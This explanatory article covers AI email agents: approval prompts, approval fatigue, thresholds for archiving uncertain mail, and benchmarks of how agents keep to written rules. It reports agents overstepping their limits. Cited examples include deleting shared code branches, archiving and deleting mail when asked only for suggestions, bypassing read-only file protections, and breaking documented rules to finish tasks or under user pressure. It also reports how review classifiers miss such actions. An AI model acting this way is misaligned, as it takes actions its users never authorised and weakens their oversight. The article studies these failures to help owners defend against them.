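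Approvals should also expire. A reply approved at nine may be wrong by noon because a colleague has answered in the meantime, so a new message in the thread is a good reason to cancel the approval. Approval for a list of old newsletters can safely last until the evening.

An approval typed into the chat has none of these limits unless the model adds them. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the company's coding agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a program's code). The agent deleted branches on the shared server that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have been someone else's.

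Anthropic built a classifier, a second model that reviews proposed actions, partly to catch such cases. It let through 17 per cent, or about nine, of 52 real actions in which the coding agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said, or an earlier approval of a similar action, as permission.

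An email agent can misread which messages a user's reply covers. If it reports that it has archived 20 of 200 old messages and the user replies "continue", that could mean the next 20, the other 180, or any old message it finds later. One of Anthropic's suggested replies to its 847-message list is "Keep Morning Brew and the Figma updates. Delete everything else." That means deleting 761 messages if the list is still in the model's context, but "everything else" could mean the rest of the mailbox if the list has dropped out. If the harness has saved the list, the reply can apply only to the messages on it.

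A refusal also needs to be specific. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents are designed to look for another way to do a task after a user denies a request. An agent that isn't allowed to trash thirty messages might archive them instead. The harness could therefore block any change to those messages for the rest of the session. But if the user refuses to let an agent forward a message, the harness has no equally simple way to stop the agent from copying the text into a new one, which is another reason to hold all outgoing mail.

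### How current products ask

Claude's Gmail connector lets the model search, draft, send, reply to and forward emails. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude asks the user by default before each send, reply or forward, except in auto mode. In auto mode, it can take these actions without asking unless an automated check flags them as risky or the user's organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions.

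In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who are used to approving every email Claude sends through Gmail might not expect a new session to send one without asking. They can switch back to manual approval or, where the option is available, set the sending tool to "Always ask". Company administrators can set each action to always allowed, needing approval or blocked, and Anthropic says individual users can't override these settings.

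Claude in Chrome, which operates the mailbox through its web page, has a manual mode, an automatic mode and one that skips all approvals. Anthropic prohibits it from permanently deleting emails or emptying the trash in any mode. The guide doesn't make clear whether the software enforces this or the model has only learned to refuse. It suggests returning to manual approval for work with real consequences, such as "messages sent as you".

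The riskiest choice for email is probably "Always allow actions on this site", because in webmail that permission covers the entire mailbox. Claude still asks before downloading files, entering sensitive information or granting authorisations. Sending email isn't on that list, although Anthropic's clean-up page says Claude asks before clicking "send". An owner who wants to be sure of being asked can approve actions one at a time.

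ChatGPT has up to four permission settings for a connected app, depending on the account. It can ask before every action, ask only before making changes, take low-risk actions without asking, or take all actions without asking. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists sending email and deleting records among the actions that may need additional review. The standard account-wide menu doesn't include the most permissive setting, though it may be available for a single app.

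On ChatGPT's approval card, the user can allow one action or, in some cases, all future supported actions from that account. OpenAI doesn't offer the permanent option for actions that require additional safety review, and it may deny a sensitive request without asking the user. When TechRadar's reviewer tried Gemini, it replied that it couldn't send email directly but could help with drafts.

### Approval fatigue

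People who see many requests tend to stop reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue. Anthropic's first article on auto mode reported that Claude Code users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent. These rates alone are weak evidence of fatigue, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 97 per cent of prompts if 97 per cent were harmless. Users also rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude showed them, which is stronger evidence, though rejecting a plan may just be a way of asking for changes.

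Anthropic also tested this directly by having 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replacing one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The automatic classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, and its rate didn't fall as sessions grew longer.

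Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, where a bad command could not damage anything of theirs, and people may well be more careful with their own mail. But the decline within a session is harder to attribute to low stakes, since the stakes were equally low at the start.

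People did much better in an experiment that more closely resembled email use. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who were asked to approve each action individually blocked 59.6 per cent of those seven and allowed 94.1 per cent of the necessary actions.

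Several differences could account for the gap between 13.6 and 59.6 per cent. Yan's participants saw 18 requests in plain language and should have refused more than a third of them. Anthropic's testers were trying to write code and saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. This suggests but doesn't establish that people can review an agent's work reasonably well when the requests are few and a fair number should be refused, because the two studies also differed in their participants and in how serious the bad actions were.

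Of the 34 people who had to approve each of the assistant's actions, 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to delete.

Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved 67 per cent of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40 per cent in the group that was asked about every action. The comparison is imperfect, because the group that set rules saw only the actions their own rules required them to approve. Even so, "ask" was clearly less cautious than it appears. Participants in all the groups reported feeling highly in control, so an owner's sense of control is poor evidence that the confirmations work.

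### How many requests are worth making

Suppose an agent handles 150 messages a day and gets six of them wrong. If it asks the owner about every message and each answer takes four seconds, the owner spends ten minutes a day answering. The agent could instead handle the 120 routine messages itself and present the 30 doubtful ones in a single list, which would take the owner two minutes. If five of the six mistakes were among those 30, the owner would still review all but one of them.

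If the owner spots the same share of mistakes either way, asking about everything is slightly better, because it gives them a chance to catch all six. That advantage disappears if their detection rate over 150 requests is only five sixths of their rate over 30, say 50 per cent instead of 60. Anthropic measured a much steeper fall. The table uses Anthropic's rates of 17 per cent for the first 50 requests and 5 per cent after that, and assumes the mistakes are spread evenly over the day.

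| What the agent asks about | Owner's time | Mistakes shown | Caught at a steady 17% | Caught when the rate falls to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 messages | 10 minutes | 6 | 1.02 | 0.54 |
| The 30 most doubtful | 2 minutes | 5 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 30 chosen at random | 2 minutes | 1.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With fatigue included, the short list catches over 50% more mistakes in a fifth of the time. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the same argument about coding agents, treating the reviewer's attention as limited. It concludes that sending only some actions to a person for review is safer than sending all of them.

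The last row shows that the result depends heavily on the sorting. At these rates, the short list beats asking about everything only if it contains at least four of the six mistakes. An agent that is confidently wrong about routine mail would leave too many mistakes off the list, and its owner would do better with more questions, even though they are tiring.

The catch rates are also very low in absolute terms, since they come from people approving code. At the rate in Yan's study, the owner would catch about three mistakes a day with the short list. They could probably catch more by using some of the time they saved to check each message more carefully. Ten minutes for 30 messages allows 20 seconds each, which is enough to open and read them.

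### Replacing some of the requests

An automatic reviewer can do much of the routine checking. Anthropic tested one such classifier on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its own staff, and it wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of them. If that rate held for email, an agent taking 150 actions a day would be wrongly blocked less than once a day on average.

The 89 per cent success rate is less likely to carry over to email. Anthropic's testers faced clearly dangerous commands, whereas trashing an email is an ordinary command that is wrong only if the owner wanted to keep the message. The 17 per cent miss rate on real oversteps is probably a better guide, because those cases also depended on what the user had agreed to. Anthropic advises against using the classifier as a substitute for careful human review when the stakes are high.

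A good reviewer also doesn't help much if it refers every doubtful case to a person who then approves it. In a third group in Yan's study, a model screened the assistant's actions first. It flagged all seven unrequested actions, but participants still approved 46 per cent of them. Across the three groups, people approved the permanent deletion of the timesheet 45 of the 107 times they were asked, which is a strong reason to keep permanent deletion on the forbidden list.

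Owners can test whether they are still paying attention to what they approve. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting test cases among the requests and giving reviewers a break, or other work, when they miss one. The harness could occasionally add an obviously wrong item to the approval list, such as a message from the owner's partner, and leave that message untouched even if the owner approves the action. If the owner does approve it, the lists are too long or too frequent. An office can also rotate reviewing among colleagues, but a private owner usually has nobody to hand it to.

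*Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that users may repeatedly approve an action out of habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. A harness that learns to stop asking about anything the user always allows could therefore be learning from the user's least careful decisions. Yan proposes a safer way to learn from approvals, in which the system notices a pattern, such as repeated approvals of mail to one recipient, and suggests a narrow rule for the user to confirm. The system would still ask about new recipients.

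For actions that can be undone, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, or an option to reverse the action afterwards. The agent then treats silence as approval, though it should treat silence as refusal when it asks for permission, so this method is suitable only if the user would notice a mistake in time. It suits archiving if the user reads a daily report of what the agent moved. If the harness can also restore a whole batch with one command, the agent could even archive newsletters in bulk without asking. The user would then have fewer requests to answer, most of them about outgoing mail, and more time to read each one.

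## What to do when unsure: setting the threshold for leaving mail alone

An owner can let the agent archive routine mail without asking, but the agent still has to judge which mail is routine. A message headed "Your account" from an unfamiliar address could be a sales pitch or the only notice of an unpaid bill. The usual instruction for such cases is to leave the message unread in the inbox, as if the owner had no agent.

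### Why unread, and why in the inbox

If the agent leaves a newsletter in the inbox that the owner would have archived, the owner sees it the next time they check their mail and archives it in perhaps five seconds. If the agent archives an unpaid bill, the owner may not learn of it until the late fee arrives.

An agent that is unsure about a message should leave it unread in the inbox, because many people use their unread mail as a to-do list and marking the message as read would take it off that list. People who ignore unread marks lose nothing if the agent leaves them in place. For outgoing mail, the equivalent default is to save a draft.

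An instruction to leave mail alone when unsure doesn't define "unsure". A language model can rarely be certain what the owner wants done with an email, so an agent that followed the instruction strictly would leave almost everything alone. An agent that followed it loosely could archive anything more likely than not to be junk, and would be wrong about nearly half of the borderline cases. The owner needs a probability threshold and a way to choose it, and researchers worked on both in the 1990s.

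### From "tell me" and "do it" to expected utility

*Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) describes an email agent, built at the MIT Media Laboratory, that learned by watching its user. It stored a description of each message (sender, recipients, subject keywords, whether the user had replied) and what the user did with it. When a new message came in, the agent found the most similar stored messages (five, for example) and predicted the user's next action from what the user had done with those.

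It also computed a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score was high if the user had treated the closest past messages in the same way, and low if the user had treated them differently or the memory held few similar messages. For instance, if only two of the five were close enough to count, the score couldn't exceed 0.4.

The user set two thresholds for each kind of action. Above the "tell-me" threshold, the agent suggested the action. Above the higher "do-it" threshold, it took the action and listed it in a report the user could inspect. Maes and Kozierok pointed out that a user could set a higher do-it threshold for actions that are harder to reverse.

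Maes described the approach again in a 1994 article. According to Brandeis University's *Agents*, a set of lecture notes on that article, the email agent learned to prioritise, delete, forward, sort and archive messages, and could ask other agents for advice. Asking for advice helped because a new agent has no memory to consult. In *Collaborative Interface Agents*, the MIT group tested this on the real mail of two graduate students. A new agent working alone needed about 40 examples before it could make suggestions consistently, even with a tell-me threshold of only 0.1.

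Users had to choose their thresholds by looking at how the agent had performed so far, because its scores weren't probabilities. A score of 0.4, for example, didn't mean that the agent was right four times in ten.

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz showed how to calculate the thresholds from a probability instead. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that worked alongside Outlook. LookOut used the message the user had open to estimate the probability that they wanted to schedule something. It then opened the calendar with an appointment filled in, asked the user, or did nothing. The estimate came from a text classifier that Horvitz's team had first trained on about 500 messages relevant to the calendar and 500 that weren't.

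If the program can't ask the user, there are four possible outcomes: it acts or doesn't, and the user wanted it to or didn't. Horvitz gives each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the user, and weights that number by the outcome's probability. The program should act when acting has the higher expected utility. Letting the program ask creates two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking and one between asking and acting.

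Both thresholds can change with the circumstances. An unwanted interruption is worse for someone concentrating on another task, so the program should require a higher probability before it acts. Someone in a hurry loses more if the program doesn't help, which lowers the threshold. LookOut came with default utilities, but users could enter their own or set the two thresholds directly.

LookOut's mistakes were easier for users to catch than those of an agent that archives mail. A wrong guess opened an unwanted calendar, which the user could see and close, whereas a wrongly archived message disappears from view.

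### Deriving the thresholds for archiving

Horvitz's method also works for archiving, with seconds of the owner's time in place of utilities. Let p be the probability that archiving a message is right, b the time it saves the owner if it is, L the expected loss if it isn't, and a the time the owner takes to answer a question about it. Leaving the message alone counts as zero. On average:

- archiving gains pb − (1 − p)L
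- asking gains pb − a, assuming that the owner always answers correctly

Comparing these with zero and with each other gives three conditions:

- archiving beats leaving when p > L/(L + b)
- asking beats leaving when p > a/b
- asking beats archiving when p < 1 − a/L

So the agent should leave a message alone if p is below a/b, ask if p is between a/b and 1 − a/L, and archive if p is higher. If questions take so long to answer that this middle range doesn't exist, the agent should never ask, and should archive only if p is above L/(L + b).

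Chow published a simpler version of this rule in 1970, for models that can decline to make a prediction when they are likely to be wrong. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for declining, a model should answer only if its probability of being right is above 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the model answers "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, answers "no" if it is below 0.2, and declines in between. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys models of this kind.

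Chow's rule is the special case of the conditions above where b = L = 1 and a = c, so it treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. In a mailbox, wrongly archiving a message can do hundreds of times as much harm as leaving a newsletter in the inbox, so an email agent should leave mail alone over a wide range of probabilities and archive only over a narrow one.

Suppose an owner receives 100 messages in a day, b is 5 seconds and a is 4 seconds. The probability that archiving is right is 0.99 for 60 of the messages, 0.90 for 25 and 0.60 for 15. Using the earlier figures for misplaced mail, L is 95 seconds if the owner catches 99% of mistakes in time and 1,830 seconds if the owner catches half. In both cases, asking is better than leaving a message alone when the probability is above 0.8. The agent should archive without asking when the probability is above 0.958 if L is 95 seconds, or above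 0.998 if L is 1,830 seconds.

| | L = 95 seconds | L = 1,830 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 60 messages at p = 0.99 | Archive | Ask |
| 25 messages at p = 0.90 | Ask | Ask |
| 15 messages at p = 0.60 | Leave | Leave |
| Expected wrong archives | 0.6 | 0 |
| Time the owner spends answering | 100 seconds | 340 seconds |
| Net time saved | About 250 seconds | About 70 seconds |

The agent judges mail equally well in both columns, but when mistakes are hard to find, it can't archive anything on its own. The owner then spends nearly six minutes answering 85 questions, for a net saving of about a minute. To archive the 60 easy messages without asking, the agent would have to cut its errors on them from one in 100 to about one in 460. Making mistakes easier to find and undo may improve the agent's usefulness more than switching to a better model.

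The assumption that the owner always answers correctly matters a great deal. Suppose the owner catches only 60 per cent of the wrong suggestions, roughly the rate in Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant. Even with L at 95, each question about a message at 0.90 then loses 3.3 seconds on average, so the agent should leave those 25 messages alone. The owner would have to catch about 95 per cent of the wrong suggestions before those questions were worth asking. With L at 1,830, the agent should leave all 100 messages alone. So if the owner is tired or in a hurry, an unsure agent should usually leave the message where it is.

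### How far to trust the agent's confidence

The formulas need a probability, and the simplest way to get one from a language model is to ask it how sure it is. The number is useful if the model is calibrated, meaning it is right on roughly 90 in 100 of the messages it rates at 90 per cent.

Small errors in the model's confidence matter because the threshold for archiving is close to 1. In the example with L at 95, archiving the 60 easy messages saves the owner 240 seconds. If the model assigns them 0.99 but is right only 95 per cent of the time, the agent makes three mistakes instead of 0.6, and the saving disappears. Understated confidence also wastes time. If the model assigns those messages 0.90 when the true figure is 0.99, the agent asks 60 needless questions and the saving falls to 57 seconds.

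Maes and Kozierok tested seven early calendar agents on several months' worth of meeting problems. All seven came to have high confidence in most of their correct predictions and low confidence in almost all of their wrong ones. However, the users were simulated, and Maes and Kozierok expected agents to take longer to reach this point with real people, who are less consistent. The result also doesn't carry over to language models. The calendar agents' confidence score depended on how many similar cases they had seen that user handle, so an unfamiliar case automatically scored low. A language model generates a confidence figure such as "95 per cent" in the same way as any other text, and can do so for a sender it has never encountered.

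An owner shouldn't rely on the model's stated confidence until they have compared it with their own decisions. The harness can log the confidence beside each suggestion, and the owner's answers will show how often the model was right at each level. The confidence doesn't have to be exact, because, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* notes about Chow's rule, if the threshold is 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

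The amount of checking needed depends on L. To be 95 per cent sure that the agent's most confident group meets the threshold for archiving, the owner would have to check about 70 of those messages without finding a mistake if L is 95, and about 1,370 if L is 1,830. At 60 such messages a day, collecting enough would take just over a day in the first case and over three weeks in the second. An owner who can easily recover from mistakes can therefore find out much sooner whether the agent's confidence is reliable.

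The owner answers questions only about messages the agent was unsure of, so an agent that is confidently wrong about some kind of mail could archive it for months without adding a mistake to the log. The harness can correct for this by also asking the owner about a few messages picked at random from those the agent would have archived.

Another approach is to base confidence on message counts instead of asking the model for an estimate. skills.sh's *Email Whiz*, a second set of Gmail instructions for agents, puts a proposed filter in its "high" confidence band, above 80 per cent, if the sender sent at least 20 recent messages and the user has replied to fewer than 5 per cent of them. An owner can check these figures, which is an advantage over a number from the model. But people also rarely reply to their bank or their child's school, so a filter that hides mail from those senders could be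 rated "high" too.

The *Email Whiz* agent must get the user's confirmation before it creates any filter, and the formulas show why it should. With b at 5 seconds, an agent that is 80 per cent sure should archive a message without asking only if a mistake would be no worse for the user than losing 20 seconds. Missing a discount code might be that minor, but missing a message from the school is unlikely to be.

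### What caution costs

Leaving one message alone does almost no harm, but the harm grows as messages accumulate. In the example, the agent leaves 15 a day, and on the stated probabilities the owner needs to see six of them, with nothing to distinguish those six from the rest. If the owner never reviews them, they reach 500 in about five weeks. Under the *Email Whiz* instructions on skills.sh, an inbox with 500 unread messages is "bankrupt", and the agent offers several options, including a "Nuclear Reset". The agent has to ask before archiving in bulk, but an owner who agreed would hide about 200 messages that they needed.

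An owner with a growing pile of unsorted mail may also tell the agent to be less careful. In the reports of file-handling agents going wrong, many users had switched to approving every action automatically. Those cases involved approvals rather than unsorted mail, but the temptation is similar. A threshold of 0.998 stops protecting the owner if they give up on it after a week, and they might have kept a threshold of 0.96 for years.

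In *Interactive Interface Agents as Recommender Systems* (1998), Fleming and Cohen, two computer scientists at the University of Waterloo, objected to the MIT design because an agent in doubt did nothing, and the user had to notice. Their example is a message from David Fleming with the subject "Hockey pool". The user files David's messages in one folder and hockey messages in another, so the two actions get almost the same score, 2.272 and 2.201. The agent therefore has very low confidence and leaves the message where it is. An inbox has the same problem, because an unread message there may be one the agent was unsure about, one it judged important, or one it hasn't processed yet.

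The default also assumes that the owner looks at the inbox, and some owners are giving that up. Siegler (2026), in *Blame My AI Agent*, describes having three agents summarise his mail each morning and build a checklist of the messages he needs to answer. At first he kept checking the inbox himself, but after a few months he was comfortable leaving it to the agents. He tells anyone still waiting for a reply that the fault is his AI agent's, not theirs or his.

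This is one writer's half-joking account, and he finds the agents very good at picking out what matters. But if he no longer opens the inbox, he will miss a message left there just as he would miss an archived one. For an owner like him, the safe default is to put every doubtful message on the checklist.

### Making doubt visible

An agent that is unsure about a message can leave it unread in the inbox and add a "not sure" label. The owner can then tell these messages from ones the agent overlooked, and find them all with one search. The triage mode in *Email Whiz* has no such category. The agent has to sort each message into one of five groups (do, delegate, defer, reference, noise), and it removes messages in the last three from the inbox. When in doubt, it has to guess, and three of the five possible guesses remove the message from the inbox.

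When a program is uncertain, Horvitz recommends "doing less", but doing it correctly. If LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. Similarly, an agent that can't tell whether its owner still needs an invoice can label it as an invoice and leave it in the inbox.

Questions can also wait until the owner has time for them. Fleming and Cohen proposed a "question box", a small counter in the corner of the screen that would show how many questions the agent had. The agent would interrupt the user only if a score exceeded a "bother" threshold set by the user. The score would depend on how close the competing actions were, how important they were, and how often the agent had recently interrupted. The proposal was not tested with users, but a daily digest of doubtful mail serves much the same purpose.

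Because the owner may read only the top of the digest, it makes more sense to start with the messages that would do the most harm if missed, such as those that mention a deadline or come from a person the owner has written to before. Sorting by uncertainty alone would put a shoe sale that the agent is 60 per cent sure is spam above a court date that it is 95 per cent sure is spam.

A question is worth more if the answer covers several messages. Suppose the 15 messages at 0.60 come from three mailing lists, five from each. Asking about each message would take 60 seconds and save 45 on average, so the agent should leave them alone. Asking once about each list would take 12 seconds and save the same 45, and the answers would also apply to messages those lists send next week. One question that settles n messages is worth asking when p exceeds a/(nb). This threshold is 0.16 for five messages,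 compared with 0.8 for one.

A mistaken answer now also applies to every message the rule covers. Fleming and Cohen's agent would therefore offer the user a choice of rules. If the user files the message from David under "Hockey", the agent proposes one rule for hockey messages from David and another for hockey messages from anyone, and the user can accept, edit or reject either.

The *Inbox Assistant* agent on skills.sh may suggest a rule unprompted if the user has deleted at least three messages from a sender in the past 14 days and the sender is still active. The user has to confirm the rule. Three deletions are weak evidence, because someone who wants to keep one message in four from a sender has a 42 per cent chance of deleting any three in a row. The suggested rules can also be too broad. For example, the agent responds to five deleted job alerts by offering to delete everything from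 linkedin.com.

Messages that the owner moves back to the inbox should count for more than messages they delete. If a right archive saves the owner 5 seconds (b) and a wrong one loses them 95 (L), one wrong archive cancels the benefit of 19 right ones. A single move back to the inbox should be enough for the harness to suspend the rule that archived the message and have the agent leave that sender's mail unread until the owner has reviewed the rule.

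## How well agents keep to prohibitions written in their instructions

Many owners write rules into the agent's instructions, such as never emptying the trash, asking before it sends anything and leaving doubtful mail unread. The model can lose such a rule when the harness shortens a long session, which is how Summer Yue explained what happened to her inbox. It can also break a rule that is still in its context. How often it does so depends a good deal on whether the owner stated the rule explicitly and whether the agent can finish the job without breaking it.

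### Limits the user left unsaid

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user, Emily, who asks an agent to look through her work inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. The agent returns a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of emails. None of them mattered, so a test that checks only for damage would pass the agent. Zhang and colleagues count it as a failure because Emily had asked only for suggestions.

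The AuthorizationBench benchmark measures how often agents exceed their instructions. Its 286 tasks were developed using language models from 44 documented cases, collected from news reports, forums, research papers and other sources. Each task comes with a list of actions that would go beyond the request. The agent works in a simulated environment that doesn't block those actions, and a simulated user answers questions but never volunteers a warning. Another model then reads the log and judges whether the agent took any of the listed actions. A person independently labelled 100 of the logs and agreed with the model on 97.

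Zhang and colleagues ran every task in three harnesses with four models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) at low and high reasoning settings, for 6,864 runs in total. In 19.2 per cent of them, the agent did something the user hadn't authorised. The rate ranged from 10.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6 per cent for GLM 5.3, both at the high setting in OpenAI's harness.

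The 19.2 per cent mainly measures how well agents infer what a user would object to, rather than how often they disobey written prohibitions. Zhang and colleagues don't say how many tasks state an explicit prohibition, but most probably leave the limit implied. During construction, a model checked that nothing the agent could read gave the limit away, and new versions of a task could not add text that named or discouraged the unauthorised action. Most tasks therefore probably resemble Emily's request, where the limit follows from the word "suggest", whereas Yue's instruction also told the agent not to act until she said so. The figure is probably also too high for everyday work, because the tasks come from situations in which agents had already gone wrong.

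Someone writing rules can still learn from the pattern of failures. In 87 pairs of tasks that differed in the kind of pressure on the agent, it overstepped in 23.5 per cent of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6 per cent under malicious pressure, such as a planted message or a forged approval. Ordinary pressures are common in mailboxes. For example, an urgent message may sit next to the ones the user asked about, or the permitted way of doing something may take more steps than the forbidden one.

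Overall, agents overstepped at about the same rate with the low reasoning setting (19.3 per cent) as with the high one (19.1 per cent). With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0 to 13.9 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2 to 19.6 per cent.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0 per cent of runs, compared with 21.6 per cent for those that did not. Consulting the user may not explain the difference, because agents may be more likely to ask when the limit is easy to see, and might then have respected it anyway. The simulated user was also instructed to refuse every unauthorised proposal, whereas people who reviewed each action in Yan's experiment approved 40 per cent of the unrequested ones. In 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both asked something and overstepped, it asked only after overstepping, as an email agent would if it trashed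 forty messages and then asked whether that was acceptable.

Zhang and colleagues also ran 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration. The agent overstepped at least once in 24.3 per cent of these sets of three runs. If oversteps happened at random at the overall rate, the figure would be about 47 per cent, so an agent evidently tends to overstep on the same tasks each time. An owner who watches an agent do a job a few times can therefore learn something about how it will do that job later, as long as the conditions stay the same.

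### What changes when the owner states the limit

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 76 tasks, each with and without a passage stating what the user had consented to. A typical task is to tidy a folder that contains junk files and the only copy of a company's database password. The agent should remove the junk and ask about the rest. The researchers turned off the harness's approval requests, so nothing else prevented a deletion.

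Claude Code went out of scope in 0 to 3.9 per cent of tasks when the prompt included the passage stating the limit, and in 15.8 to 21.1 per cent when it didn't, depending on which of three models it was running. Qu and colleagues consider the passage a problem for test designers, because an agent can follow the text instead of working out the limit for itself. An agent's owner would include the passage for the same reason.

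The effect was much smaller in their main set of 500 tasks. Claude Code running GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4 per cent of the tasks that didn't mention scope and 11.8 per cent of those that explicitly ruled something out. With MiniMax-M2.7, the rates were 13.2 and 10.1 per cent. Differences of this size could be due to chance.

The 76 pairs are the cleaner comparison, because only the passage changed. But Qu and colleagues chose those tasks by hand, and when they repeated part of the experiment with a different random seed, one of the rates without the passage was 6.6 per cent instead of 21.1. The larger set varied the wording, the files and several other features at once, which makes it more representative but can hide the effect of any one of them. Stating the limit probably helps, by an amount that depends heavily on the task, but it isn't sufficient. In one run, the prompt explicitly put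 some files out of scope, and the agent still deleted a whole folder, including a file marked "do not delete".

In the main set, the harness made a larger difference than the wording. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7 per cent of tasks in Claude Code but only 1.1 per cent in OpenHands, an open-source harness that Qu and colleagues describe as asking before it continues. This difference may not hold for current versions, because the three harnesses averaged between 18.1 and 19.7 per cent in AuthorizationBench, which used newer versions.

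The strongest evidence in favour of written rules comes from newer models. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one partway through, and had a second model play the user and supply the tool results from there. In one scenario, the agent had to edit a file that turned out to be read-only. It could stop or bypass the protection, for example by changing the file's permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra bypassed it more often than DeepSeek V4 Pro or Kimi K3. When the project's instruction file explicitly prohibited this, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing it entirely. Kimi K3 continued, which fits a warning from its developer, Moonshot, about "excessive proactiveness".

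The GPT-5.6 result suggests that a model's behaviour without a rule can be a poor guide to whether it will follow one. A model that takes a lot of initiative when given no limits may still obey a clear prohibition.

*Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents* (2026) reports an even better record. GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol did office tasks whose instructions forbade one tool, and they never used it in 840 runs. In 30 of those runs, the agent learned that using the tool would count an unfinished item towards its target, and each time it set the item aside instead.

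Terra committed no violations in any group of 84 test runs, but its true violation rate could still be as high as 3.5 per cent. At that rate, an email agent that faced a rule once a day would break it about once a month. Pooling all 840 runs lowers the upper bound to about 0.36 per cent, or a little over one violation a year, but this is optimistic because it treats repeated runs of the same tasks as independent. An owner could accept either rate for a rule about archiving newsletters, but even one violation a year is too many for permanent deletion, especially since an enforced limit is available.

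### When the rule stands in the way of the task

Agents break prohibitions much more often when obeying them means leaving the job unfinished. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), a set of simulated work tasks, the agent could read the rule in documents supplied with the task. Agents committed 1,016 violations in runs where they were under pressure to persist. In 99.1 per cent of these, the rule had appeared in a tool result, nearly always before the agent began the work itself. In 87 of a sample of 98 of these violations, the agent had written down the rule in its reasoning before acting. One agent noted that the documents reserved a procedure for "re-sending a payment the bank returned", then used it for something else. In 83 per cent of the sampled violations, the agent gave the user's goal as its reason for overriding the rule.

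In these failures, the model gave priority to a request that conflicted with a rule. The rule was still in the context, and making it more prominent would probably not have prevented many of the failures.

*Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) tests agents on three tasks in which a documented rule makes the user's request impossible to carry out. The agent has to break the rule or report that it couldn't finish. A harness that pushed the agent to persist raised the violation rate in every model. The rate also varied with the user's behaviour. When the user asked for the basis of each action, agents broke the rule in 41.7 per cent of runs, about the same as without the push to persist. The rate averaged 53.7 per cent when the user stayed silent, agreed with everything or left decisions to the agent, and was highest, at 65.3 per cent, when the user left decisions to the agent.

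An email agent is in much the same position when its owner asks for an empty inbox by morning, tells it not to archive client mail without approval, and goes to sleep. The agent can obey the prohibition only by leaving client mail in the inbox and reporting that it didn't finish. The high rates come from tasks designed to create a conflict between the task and the prohibition, so they don't apply to a request to sort newsletters. But owners can easily create the same conflict by accident.

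Agents may also break a rule when other people pressure them. *Concordat* (2026) includes tests of a customer-service agent that had to get a clear yes from the customer before changing anything. With cooperative customers, an agent running Claude Haiku followed this rule in all 50 tasks. When customers pressured it, it made unconfirmed changes in 29 of 128 runs, and an agent running GPT-4.1 did so in 13 of 50. These are small or fairly old models, and stronger ones may follow the rule more reliably under pressure. Still, an owner who tests an agent only on polite, routine email could see a perfect record and learn little about how it will handle a third reminder marked "urgent".

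### Rules in a long conversation

An email agent may process hundreds of messages in a session, so a rule given near the start can end up far from the agent's latest action while still in its context. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) tested whether this distance makes models less likely to follow a rule. The study ran twelve models through a simulated debugging session with eight formatting rules. Three were requirements, such as including an incident number in every reply, and five were prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. Each model read the rules in a file at turn 2 and had to write a detailed report at some point between turns 5 and 25.

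Mistral Large 3 followed an instruction to avoid bullet points in 73 per cent of trials at turn 5, 33 per cent at turn 16 and 20 per cent at turn 25. It followed an instruction to include the incident number every time. Gamage concludes that models become less likely to obey prohibitions as a conversation gets longer but continue to obey requirements, and warns that they could also stop obeying security rules such as never revealing a password.

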